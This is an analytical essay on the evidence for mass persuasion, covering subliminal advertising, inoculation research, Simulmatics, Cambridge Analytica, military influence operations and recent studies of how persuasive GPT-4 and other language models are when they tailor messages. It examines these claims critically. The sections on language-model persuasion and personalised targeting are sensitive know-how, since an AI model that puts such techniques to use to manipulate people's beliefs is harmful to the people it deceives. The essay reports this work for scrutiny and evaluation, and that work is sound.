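While newspapers were reporting on the prisoners, a similar fear arose about advertising in cinemas. In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen of a New Jersey cinema, too briefly for anyone to notice. Such messages are called subliminal, meaning below the threshold of awareness. Vicary claimed that over six weeks, in which some 45,000 customers attended, popcorn sales had risen by about 58 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent.

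Vicary was selling the technique through his own company, and he did not publish a full description of the test or any figures from a comparable cinema without the messages. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a television programme and found no rise in telephone calls. When it asked viewers to guess the message, many reported feeling hungry or thirsty, which matched what they had read about Vicary. In 1962 Vicary told the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

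Richard Gafford assessed subliminal persuasion for the CIA's internal journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in 1958. He accepted that people can respond to things they do not consciously notice. But he saw so many uncontrollable variables between a hidden message and a particular action that he thought its practical use extremely limited, and his judgment has held up better than Vicary's.

Later experiments found small effects in narrow conditions. In 2006 Johan Karremans and two colleagues in the Netherlands flashed the name of an iced tea brand at students and then asked them to choose a drink. The name made students more likely to choose that brand if they were already thirsty, and they chose within minutes. Charles Trappey had combined 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice in 1996 and found an average correlation of about 0.06, or roughly 0.12 SD. Anthony Greenwald and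 Anthony Pratkanis, who had both worked on the sleeper effect, tested commercial self-help tapes with hidden messages on 237 people for a month. Some tapes were meant to improve memory and others self-esteem, and the researchers switched the labels on half of them. Neither kind of tape had its advertised effect, but more than a third of the listeners believed they had improved in the way the label promised.

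The European Union nevertheless banned some uses of subliminal techniques in Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The article forbids AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. On present evidence, a flashed slogan would rarely meet that test. The ban on manipulation and deception covers more plausible dangers, such as a false statement that people can consciously read and that costs them their savings. Legislators may reasonably ban a technique before anyone has made it work, but neither the ban nor predictions of superhuman AI persuasion are evidence that subliminal techniques are powerful.

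### Teaching people to resist

The prisoners' experience also raised the question of how to prepare people for hostile persuasion. The Defense Department's committee heard that many young soldiers could not answer their instructors because they knew little about communism or about their own country. The Chinese had tried hard to win over factory workers, but one worker told the committee, "We'd heard all that guff before." In *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*, a paper for the Air Force, Schein (1963) advised the services to stop expecting total resistance, which no war had ever produced. He wanted soldiers to learn in advance what captivity was like and to discuss in groups how they might cope with it.

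Former members of Hovland's Army team had already tested whether hearing the other side in advance protects people against later persuasion. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis played high-school students a talk arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. As in the Army's 1945 test, some students heard a one-sided version and others a two-sided version. Both versions changed opinions by about the same amount. A week later, some of the students heard a second talk arguing the opposite. Among these students, the net shift from the first talk was 2 per cent for those who had heard the one-sided version and 61 per cent for those who had heard the two-sided version.

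William McGuire, a psychologist trained at Yale, turned this into a general theory. He compared the mind to a body raised without germs, which is healthy but defenceless. For example, people believe they should brush their teeth after every meal, but they have never heard anyone attack the idea and have no practice defending it. He proposed to "inoculate" them with a weak attack followed by a refutation. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on 130 students, who rated such beliefs on a 15-point scale. Two days after the preparation, the students read a strong attack.

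| What students read | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.6 |
| Attack, with no preparation | 6.6 |
| Arguments for the belief, then the attack | 7.4 |
| Weak objections with refutations, then the attack | 10.3 |

The attack alone lowered belief by 6 points. Giving people supporting arguments beforehand prevented about an eighth of that loss, while showing them objections and refutations prevented about three-fifths. In a related experiment, refuting one set of objections also gave some protection against different ones. McGuire later called a popular account of the work "A Vaccine for Brainwash", although he had not starved or isolated the students he tested. He had also chosen beliefs that almost no one disputes, whereas most propaganda concerns questions on which people have already heard several sides. A 2010 review by John Banas and Stephen Rains put the average benefit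 of inoculation over no preparation at 0.43 standard deviations.

Researchers have since adapted the idea to misinformation. They call it "prebunking", which means warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they meet it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge and Bristol and at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, tested short cartoon videos about techniques such as emotional language and false dichotomies. In six online experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques. The video on emotional language improved recognition by about half a standard deviation.

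The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, which Google owns. Within a day, viewers and a randomly chosen control group that had not seen the videos got one question asking which technique a headline used. Among the 22,632 people who responded, those who had seen a video answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often, or roughly 0.1 SD. This effect was about a fifth of the one in the survey experiment. It probably shrank partly because of distraction and the delay, and partly because one multiple-choice question replaced a set of ratings, so the ratio is only approximate.

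The YouTube test measured whether viewers could recognise a technique, not whether they went on to believe or share fewer falsehoods. Training may also make people distrust everything. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed experiments on inoculation-based games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false. Google has an interest in a remedy that leaves YouTube's content and advertising in place, though it published the small field result along with the larger ones. The videos are cheap, at a reported cost of about 5 cents a view, so a 5-point gain works out at one extra correct answer for every dollar spent.

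## Simulmatics and SCL: selling audience research to armies and campaigns

James Vicary offered advertisers a technique he had barely tested. Two later firms, which sold audience research to both armies and election campaigns, also promised more than they had measured. The Simulmatics Corporation of New York started with the 1960 presidential election and then worked for the Pentagon in Vietnam. SCL Group of London sold its services to defence ministries and advised politicians in Asia, Africa and the Caribbean before setting up Cambridge Analytica to work on American elections.

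### Sorting voters into 480 types

Edward Greenfield, who ran an advertising and political consulting business, founded Simulmatics in 1959. Kramer writes in *History Does Not Compute*, a review of the historian Jill Lepore's book about the firm, that Greenfield had watched a computer on television correctly forecast Eisenhower's victory in 1952 and thought such a machine might help the Democrats. His chief scientist was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Several of the firm's recruits had trained in psychological warfare. Harold Lasswell and Paul Lazarsfeld, by then senior figures in persuasion research, advised on the design.

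The team bought old Gallup and Roper polls covering more than 100,000 people rather than interviewing voters itself. It sorted the respondents into 480 types by region, size of town, income, sex, party, race and religion. Digital Trends gives the example of a Midwestern, rural, Protestant woman on a lower income. The researchers also grouped the poll questions into 52 clusters, on subjects such as the hydrogen bomb and Senator McCarthy. A table of 24,960 cells recorded how many people of each type had been for, against or undecided on each subject. Punching the cards took a long time, but the computer could then answer a question in about 40 minutes.

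To forecast a state's vote, the researchers combined the types in proportion to their numbers there:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₄₈₀*v*₄₈₀

Here *V* is the Democratic share in the state, each *w* is the share of the state's voters who belong to one type, and each *v* is the Democratic share within that type. The formula assumes that people of one type vote alike throughout a region, so that Ohio and Iowa differ only in their mix of types. This assumption made it possible to forecast results in small states, where the polls had reached only a few people.

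Greenfield and Pool made large claims for the model. Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an essay by Lepore, quotes their example of a candidate considering a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. They said they could predict the speech's effect on each of 1,000 groups. They might then advise the candidate that the speech would lose 2 to 3 per cent of the vote in Southern states the Democrats would win anyway, but gain half a per cent in a crucial Northern one.

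The polls could not support that precision. Dividing 100,000 interviews evenly among 480 types gives about 208 per type, and a percentage based on 208 people has a margin of error of about 7 points. Errors partly cancel when types are combined, but even 25,000 interviews leave a margin of 0.6 points, more than the gain Greenfield and Pool proposed to detect. More interviews would not have solved the main problem, which was that the polls recorded what people thought of civil rights, not how a speech would change their votes. The model's estimate of a speech's effect was therefore an assumption made by its builders.

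### Advice for the Kennedy campaign

The campaign's main question in August 1960 was whether John F. Kennedy's Catholicism would lose him the election. Pool and the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson described the method a year later in *The Simulmatics Project*. They assumed that Protestant Democrats who had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic would desert Kennedy if religion dominated the campaign. They had little evidence about Catholic Republicans, so they guessed that one in three would switch to Kennedy.

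The simulation suggested that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes his religion would lose him, while a bitter public argument might still win over Catholics and others. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the firm's conclusion that "the net worst has been done". Kennedy did confront the issue, most famously before Protestant ministers in Houston in September.

It is doubtful that Kennedy did so because of the simulation. His press secretary, Pierre Salinger, denied that the campaign had used the machine, though the campaign had good reason to deny it. Pool and Abelson wrote that Kennedy's strategy had mostly matched their advice, but that other people had given the same advice. They hoped only to have strengthened a few correct decisions, a much more modest claim than those in the sales proposal.

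Their best evidence was a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated vote and the election result across 32 states, mostly outside the South (1 would be a perfect match in pattern). That is a good result for polls that were nearly all at least two years old. But correlation measures whether a forecast puts the states in roughly the right order and spacing, so a forecast that was 5 points too high everywhere would score just as well. States with many Catholics and Democrats were also likely to favour Kennedy whatever he said in Houston. The simulation had some success in predicting votes, but it did not show whether the campaign had changed any.

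Kennedy won by about 113,000 votes out of 68 million, so almost anyone who had helped him could claim to have made the difference. When the firm's role became public, there was near-universal condemnation of what looked like a sinister advantage, according to *The People Machine*, an article for the Computer History Museum (Spicer, 2020). Lasswell, who had advised on the project, called it the "A-bomb of the social sciences". Eugene Burdick then wrote *The 480*, a novel in which such a machine manufactures a candidate. Lasswell admired the firm and its critics feared it, but they all assumed it was powerful, which didn't hurt its reputation with potential clients.

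### From shampoo to Saigon

Simulmatics had trouble turning this fame into useful work. Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook*, another review of Lepore's book, lists strategies for selling shampoo and dog food among the firm's projects, and adds that the firm attempted, rather than achieved, most of what it advertised. In 1962 the *New York Times* hired it to help analyse the midterm election results. The firm's staff could not run the newspaper's IBM computer properly, according to getAbstract's summary of the book, and the paper ended the contract after further failures.

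The Pentagon was a steadier customer, and Spicer reports that contracts from its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) brought in money in most years. Some of this paid for counting how often foreign newspapers and broadcasts used keywords that might signal a coming revolution. By 1966 the firm had an office in Saigon, where it surveyed Vietnamese opinion, studied the programme that encouraged Viet Cong fighters to defect, and worked on the Hamlet Evaluation System, the military's computerised record of which settlements the government controlled. One of the firm's consultants, the psychoanalyst Walter Slote, drew conclusions about the Vietnamese personality from long interviews with four men.

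The firm struggled to staff the office because its established scientists were reluctant to go to Vietnam, so it sent less qualified people. Spicer describes the firm as in many ways a shell company that let academics do military research without the public knowing. The Air Force had also been secretive about Project Revere, but it had no private company between itself and the universities.

*The Best-Laid Schemes* (Deitchman, 1976) gives a client's view of the Vietnam research. Seymour Deitchman was a Pentagon official who had promoted and supervised such work, so he had no obvious reason to belittle it. He names Pool but not Simulmatics, and his judgement covers several contractors. He writes that for a time in 1966 and 1967 American commanders found the studies interesting and asked for more, but those who reflected on the methods came to think them "generally inadequate" and liable to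 mislead. Researchers had assumed that techniques developed at home would work in a war, among people whose language and customs they did not know, and commanders wanted answers too quickly for anyone to check them. Deitchman suspected that in some interviews prisoners had said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear.

The military judged studies partly by whether it liked their conclusions. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked for a review of psychological warfare, including how to tell whether a programme was working. The Pentagon assembled well-known experts, who pointed out that leaflets showing the Viet Cong as monsters were little use when the readers had Viet Cong relatives, and that bombing villages undid whatever the messages achieved. The military and civilian propaganda staffs both rejected the report, and Westmoreland signed a letter calling it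 unresponsive. Pool then proposed a large interview study of how shelling and air attacks affected villagers' loyalties. Deitchman thought it might be technically impossible but was worth a pilot. Westmoreland refused to allow any study of the subject.

In 1967 and 1968, according to The Tribune, Simulmatics also tried to build a machine to predict riots in American cities. Its work in Vietnam ended in 1968, and MIT students protested against Pool and the company. It filed for bankruptcy in 1970 and closed the following year. Lepore treats it as the forerunner of today's data companies, and its ambition was similar. But the firm never showed that its simulations had helped anyone persuade voters or change the loyalties of guerrillas.

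### Target audience analysis

Nigel Oakes, a British former advertising man, founded SCL in the 1990s as Strategic Communication Laboratories. From the mid-2000s it sold "target audience analysis" to armed forces. Steve Tatham, a naval officer who had commanded the British military's psychological operations group and later worked with SCL, explained the approach in a 2015 monograph for the US Army War College. An analyst first decides what behaviour the client wants, such as fewer young men joining a militia, and then works out which group's conduct would have to change. Researchers interview and survey that group in its own country about its motives, its customs and the people it trusts. They then recommend a message or some other measure that might change the group's behaviour.

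Tatham argued that military communicators wasted effort on attitudes, which predict behaviour poorly. Leon Festinger had raised the same doubt in 1964. It is a sensible reason to try to change behaviour directly, but a ministry would need a field experiment to find out whether the audience analysis had identified the right thing to change.

Official records confirm that SCL had government clients, though the sums were small. Ministers told the British Parliament in 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had paid the firm about £40,000 for training in the early 2010s and £150,000 for target audience analysis in 2014–15. American contract records show about $500,000 from the State Department for research on people Islamic State might recruit. In 2015 SCL also taught its method at NATO's strategic communications centre in Latvia, with Canadian funding. The British payments totalled less than the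 Air Force had spent on Project Revere, even before adjusting for sixty years of inflation. The parliamentary answers give the price of the analysis but no evidence of its results, though a list of defence clients was still valuable to show a political campaign.

### Personality scores from Facebook

Cambridge Analytica opened in the United States at the end of 2013 with money from Robert Mercer, a hedge fund manager and Republican donor. It offered to sort voters by personality as well as by age, income and party. Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually measure these traits with a questionnaire, which no campaign could get a whole electorate to fill in.

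Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel had published a possible substitute in 2013, in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. About 58,000 volunteers had shared their Facebook Likes with the researchers, and many had also taken a personality test. The researchers condensed tens of thousands of possible Likes into 100 patterns and fitted an equation to predict each person's traits from those patterns. They tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The correlation between predicted and tested scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits.

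These figures are impressive for predictions made from a list of Likes, but they are a weak basis for choosing what to tell a particular person. With a correlation of 0.43, someone predicted to be above average in openness is above average about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, if the scores follow a bell curve. For neuroticism, the trait that matters most for appeals to fear, the figure is about 60 per cent.

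Cambridge Analytica got its scores from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who had his own company. In 2014 Kogan paid Americans to take a personality test through a Facebook app. The US Federal Trade Commission found that 250,000 to 270,000 Americans took the test, and that the app falsely promised not to collect their names. At the time Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends. Kogan used the test-takers' data to learn which Likes went with which traits, then estimated scores for the friends and matched them to voter records. The Commission put the number of friends at 50 to 65 million, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. Facebook estimated that the app might have affected up to 87 million users worldwide.

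### What the firm told clients and what its staff knew

At a conference in New York in September 2016, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm had built a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States and held four or five thousand pieces of data on each. As a demonstration, he presented two pictures defending gun ownership. One, for anxious, conscientious people, showed a burglar breaking a window. The other, for agreeable people who valued tradition, showed a man and a boy out hunting together. Nix gave no figures for how many people either picture had persuaded.

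Senator Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican nomination paid the firm about $5.8 million, according to federal election filings. In March 2017 Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim reported in the *New York Times* that Cruz's staff had tested the firm's predictions in Oklahoma and found that more than half of the voters it had identified as Cruz supporters preferred someone else. The campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. Donald Trump's campaign paid a similar sum, and his victory made the firm famous, but its executives then conceded to the same reporters that they had not used personality targeting for Trump.

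In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, described the Facebook operation to newspapers, and the firm closed within two months. Kogan wrote to colleagues at the time that his scores had been about six times as likely to be wrong on all five traits as right on all five. He had a reason to make his work look harmless, and the figure is weaker evidence that the scores were inaccurate than it seems. If each trait were scored as low, medium or high, random guessing would be wrong on all five 32 times as often as right on all five.

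The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had better evidence because her staff had seized computers and servers from the firm's offices. In October 2020 she reported the results to the parliamentary committee that had investigated the firm. SCL and Cambridge Analytica had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly on American voters, and combined it with Kogan's data. They built their models mainly with well-known, widely available software. Their claim to hold more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans appeared to be an exaggeration. The models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, a weakness they shared with the Revere team's leaflet formula.

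The Commissioner also read internal messages in which some employees doubted that the firm's predictions were accurate or reliable, and some worried about the gap between what the leadership told the public and what the firm could do. She found no significant work for the campaigns in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party. Her findings count strongly against the firm's claims about its abilities, but they don't excuse what it did with people's data or settle whether a more capable firm could make personality targeting work.

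### A test with 3.7 million people

Sandra Matz, Kosinski, Gideon Nave and Stillwell tried to answer that question in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). They had no individual personality scores for the people they targeted, so they used their earlier data to find Likes typical of, say, extraverts, and bought Facebook advertisements aimed at people with those Likes. The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women in Britain. The version for extraverts showed women dancing with other people, and the version for introverts showed a woman alone. Each version went to both audiences. The second campaign did the same with openness and a crossword app. The third promoted a puzzle game to introverts only, and compared a tailored advertisement with the ordinary one.

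| Product | People reached | Purchases or installations | Odds with a matching advertisement, compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 390 | 1.54 times |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 500 | 1.31 times |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 1,837 | About 1.2 times |

The paper summarised this as up to 50 per cent more purchases, and newspapers repeated the figure during the Cambridge Analytica affair. But only about one woman in 8,000 bought anything from the retailer. If matching and mismatching advertisements reached equal numbers of women, matching raised purchases from about one in 10,000 to one in 6,600, a difference of 0.005 percentage points or 0.005 standard deviations. An advertiser may still profit from that when each view costs a fraction of a penny, but a campaign can learn very little from it about how many convinced voters would change sides.

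Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). Matz's team had given Facebook the advertisements and the audiences, but Facebook's software chose who in each audience saw them, favouring users it predicted would respond, so people were not randomly assigned to a version. If the extraverted advertisement did well at first with young women who often shop online, the software would show it to more of them, while showing the introverted version to other members of the same audience. More purchases from the extraverted version might then reflect who had seen it. The 3.7 million views could not correct for this, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

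Matz and her colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. The first two campaigns gave some support for this, because each version did better with its intended audience, and software that favoured one version would not produce that pattern. But the software could still have exaggerated a real advantage by finding better customers for a version when the match was good. The study makes it likely that matching helped, but how much is uncertain. Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz have since shown that even Facebook's own tool for comparing two advertisements can deliver them to different kinds of people.

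Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers control who sees which message. Ben Tappin and colleagues reported one in 2023, before language models were common campaign tools. They tested many messages on two policies, worked out which ones suited which kinds of people, and then compared tailored messages with simpler strategies. Tailoring increased the effect by 70 per cent or more on average for an immigration bill, but gave no clear advantage for a universal basic income. Using several personal traits instead of one did not help on either policy, which suggests that campaigns may gain little from buying 5,000 pieces of data per person.

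### Language models as the copywriter

Cambridge Analytica could sort people into groups, but someone still had to write a different advertisement for each group, whereas a language model can write one for every voter. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Matz and another group of colleagues, describes seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. The researchers asked ChatGPT for messages suited to a particular personality, political outlook or set of moral values, on topics including consumer products and action on climate change. People generally responded better to messages that matched their profile, even when the prompt described the trait in only one line.

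Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reached a different conclusion in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Their website collected demographic and political details from 8,587 people and passed them to GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on a political issue in real time. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not reliably more persuasive than those written for everybody. In two experiments in 2025, Lisa Argyle and colleagues similarly found that one generic argument did about as well as arguments tailored to the reader. Later that year, a much larger study of conversational AI by Hackenburg and another team found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average.

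*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes these findings as conflicting and suggests that the researchers meant different things by personalisation. That explains part of the conflict, since Matz's team mostly told the model about a person's psychology, while Hackenburg's used facts such as age, education and party. Tailoring messages to personality may work better, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

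The choice of outcome probably matters more. Matz's participants mostly judged the messages, for example by rating how persuasive they were, although some also stated what they would pay for a product. Hackenburg's participants reported their own opinions on the issue. These kinds of answers can differ widely. The soldiers who watched "The Battle of Britain" liked the film, but it barely changed their willingness to fight. In a 2018 review comparing the two kinds of measure, Daniel O'Keefe found that the message people expected to be more persuasive was in fact more persuasive only about 58 per cent of the time. An advertisement that mentions a reader's love of parties may get a higher rating because it feels familiar, without changing what the reader thinks of the product.

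In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents the participant's age, sex, education and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 per cent higher than against a person without it. GPT-4 without the information did somewhat better than people, but chance could explain the difference. The widely reported 81 per cent figure is easy to misread because it combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of knowing about the participant. The estimate was also imprecise, with a range of 26 to 161 per cent.

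Personal profiles may add less to persuasion in a conversation. When someone tells a chatbot that a carbon tax would hurt rural drivers, the chatbot can address that worry without knowing anything else about them. Greenfield had to guess voters' worries from their region, income and religion, and Nix from their Likes. If generic messages and ordinary replies account for nearly all of a chatbot's persuasive effect, rules that keep personal data away from campaigns will protect people's privacy but do little to limit how persuasive chatbots are.

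## How the US military judged its online influence campaigns

Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia, paid people to hold persuasive conversations online well before chatbots could. Staff of its WebOps programme searched social media for people who might join Islamic State, and Arabic speakers using invented identities then tried to dissuade them. In January 2017 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of the programme, drawing on documents, emails and interviews with more than a dozen people close to it. CBS Miami's *US Military Botches Online Fight Against Islamic State* carries the AP's account.

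### How WebOps kept score

The Colsa Corporation of Alabama ran WebOps under contract at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida, and also judged whether the work was succeeding. Its scoring team read the online exchanges and rated whether a target's comments expressed militant or more tolerant views. Managers separately reported the number of "engagements", meaning the tweets and comments staff had directed at potential recruits.

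The engagement count measured output, as George Creel's tally of speeches had in the First World War. One former worker told the AP that staff could program a tweet to go out every five minutes to each of a target's followers. The next day's report might list 5,000 engagements for what was often a single tweet. The worker had seen managers print out such reports for weekly briefings with Central Command officers.

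The ratings came closer to measuring opinion, but staff chose people who already seemed drawn to militancy. Someone picked during an unusually angry week will probably sound calmer later, even if nobody contacts him. To account for this, Colsa would have had to leave a random selection of targets alone and score their comments too. Nothing in the AP's account suggests that it did.

The ratings were also unreliable. In 2014 more than 40 data specialists from the Defense Department (DoD) came to Tampa to evaluate the programme. They found that any two analysts had only a 69 per cent chance of agreeing on how to score an engagement, and one of the specialists told the AP that useful conclusions required at least 90 per cent. If analysts chose between two scores, militant and tolerant, and made mistakes independently and at the same rate, 69 per cent agreement would mean that each analyst was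 right about 81 per cent of the time. Such mistakes would tend to make progress look smaller than it was. If the share of tolerant comments rose by 10 points, the measured share would rise by about 6.

Pressure from managers is more serious because it pushes all the scores in one direction. Three former members of the scoring team said a manager had encouraged them to report progress even when there was none. One of them recalled that when she asked him how the scoring worked, he spoke of "the bread we put on the table for our children". She said he wanted the reports to show some progress, but also enough remaining militancy to justify more funding.

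Central Command declined to answer the AP's questions, and Colsa referred them to Central Command. Colonel Victor Garcia, who led the division responsible for WebOps until July 2016, said that Colsa had done a good job, the data received enough scrutiny and the programme was succeeding. The specialist said that he had asked Garcia for an outside assessment, and that one of Garcia's officers had replied that it would distract staff from fighting the enemy. Garcia disputed this but would not say what he had done about the specialists' concerns.

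The critics cited by the AP were anonymous and some had left the programme unhappy, so their account of the managers' motives warrants some caution. The 69 per cent figure is more reliable because it comes from the department's own review.

### What the auditors examined

Six months before the AP's story, the department's internal watchdog concluded that Central Command had "effectively planned and executed" its messages against Islamic State (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2016). The auditors assessed procedures by interviewing officials and reviewing request forms and reports of completed work, but they did not study the audience. Even the procedures had gaps, since Central Command had never written down how staff should request, conduct and monitor web operations, and the policy authorising those operations had expired in September 2013. The audit is compatible with the AP's account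 because an office can plan its messages properly without persuading anyone.

From 2009 the Army paid Leonie Industries to produce influence material in Afghanistan and to assess its own work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contract and Controls Over Information Operations Assessments in Afghanistan Should Be Strengthened* (2013) criticized the contract for not separating the two jobs or setting measurable standards for the work. The official who supervised Leonie checked its monthly invoices against the products it had delivered, but had no objective way to tell whether the work was any good. The commander in charge put standards into the next contract. He left the existing one unchanged because it had little time left to run and because Leonie had performed successfully, although the lack of standards made its performance hard to judge.

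The auditors themselves accepted weak evidence that the military's messages in Iraq had worked. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Information Operations in a Contingency Environment* (2015), a summary of six audits, repeats an earlier finding that the messages had been effective. The evidence was a favourable trend in the American-led force's own statistics on Iraqi perceptions, and generals' opinion that the messages had helped to turn the war around. But the United States had also sent some 30,000 extra troops in 2007, and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, so Iraqi opinion might have changed just as much without the messages.

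In January 2014, Roll Call's *Do Military Propaganda Efforts Work?* relayed a *USA Today* report that Special Operations Command, which ran several influence programmes, was about to look for an independent contractor to test whether they convinced anyone. The year before, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised one of these programmes, a group of foreign-language news sites called the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. GAO called for improved evaluations in the title of its 2013 report, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Information Warfare*, Congress then effectively cancelled the initiative. GAO also examined the oversight of WebOps in 2015, but that report is classified. In testimony to Congress, GAO (2021) was still pressing for better leadership of information operations, and the Department of Defense had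 disagreed with its recommendations.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Defense Department, has published guidance on how to measure such campaigns. *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* says the department "has struggled to assess" its progress. In a worked example for the same series, Paul (2017) advised planners to start with the result they wanted and work backwards to the activities that might produce it, checking for bad assumptions and unintended consequences. He also advised choosing several measures that could detect failure as well as success. The WebOps engagement count could not detect failure, because staff could always raise it by sending the same tweet again.

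### DARPA's research on social media

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid Simulmatics in the 1960s, when it was called ARPA. In 2011 it announced a programme called Social Media in Strategic Communication, with a planned budget of $42 million. The agency wanted tools that could detect organised persuasion campaigns online, identify the people behind them, measure their effects and help the United States counter them. Universities and companies did the research and published much of it openly.

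Some of the clearest results came from detecting automated accounts. In a 2015 exercise, about 7,000 Twitter accounts discussing vaccination included 39 automated ones that were trying to influence the debate. Six teams searched for them, and the leading teams found all 39.

DARPA also funded research on spreading messages. In *Who Will Retweet This?* (2014), Kyumin Lee and colleagues, several of them at IBM, described a system that predicted which strangers on Twitter would pass on a message if asked, and they tested it by asking real users. The test measured behaviour, but retweeting takes little effort, like mailing back one of Project Revere's prepaid postcards, and it does not show that the user believed the message. The research is also clearly dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and exploitation, because a system that finds people willing to spread a flood warning can also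 find people willing to spread a rumour.

### Counting likes from outside

In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted American interests, many of them under false identities. The companies gave data on the accounts to Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre. Their report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes what the accounts did and how people responded.

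Twitter's data covered 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts over ten years. Some accounts belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, which was open about its sponsor, and the others belonged to covert campaigns. Meta's data covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, all covert. Both companies traced the activity to the United States, and Twitter also named Britain, but neither identified the organisation responsible.

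The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two accounts with the most followers in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the American military. But two videos from invented news outlets aimed at Central Asia drew hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, and the other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

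Low engagement is a reason to expect small effects. Social media companies generally show a post to more people when the first viewers react to it, so posts that almost nobody liked or shared probably reached few people. Even if a fair proportion of those viewers were persuaded, the number directly persuaded would be small.

But likes don't measure persuasion. Most people who read a post don't react to it, and some of them may believe it. Likes can also overstate persuasion, since the video of the desert farmer was popular but made no political claim. Graphika and Stanford could examine only accounts that the companies had caught, and more skilful operators may have escaped detection. Nobody had set up the campaigns with a control group, so their effect on opinion is unknown.

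The outside figures still deserve more trust than Colsa's. Graphika and Stanford reported that these campaigns had mostly failed to attract an audience, even though people who study covert influence have some interest in making it look important.

### The campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In 2024, Reuters uncovered a covert American campaign that shows engagement figures are a poor measure of harm. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (TimesLIVE, 2024), which reprints the investigation, reports that the military used accounts posing as Filipinos to attack Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, the first Covid vaccine to reach the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, formerly Twitter, almost all created in the summer of 2020. A typical tweet warned readers not to trust China, because the virus and the vaccine had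 both come from there.

A senior officer involved in the campaign told Reuters, as quoted by Democracy Now!, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud". He said the planners had not been considering public health. *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US 'Anti-Vax' Influence Campaign* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that the Philippine health department called for an investigation.

The harm depends on how many people put off vaccination, how many of them then fell ill, and whom they infected. Suppose the messages reached a million people and led one in a thousand to refuse the vaccine. That effect, 0.1 percentage points, is far too small for an ordinary survey to detect, but it would leave 1,000 more people unprotected in a pandemic. Those people might never have liked any of the messages, so engagement counts would not measure the harm either. If many people had liked the messages,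 an assessor who counted engagement would have rated the campaign a success despite the harm.

Vaccination figures also can't show how much harm the campaign did. By June 2021 only about 2.1 million of some 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but doses were scarce, and a 2017 controversy over a dengue vaccine had already damaged public trust. The campaign may have caused many deaths or none. Its planners could have foreseen the risk without measuring anything, because discouraging vaccination was part of the message.

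### Buying views and adding AI

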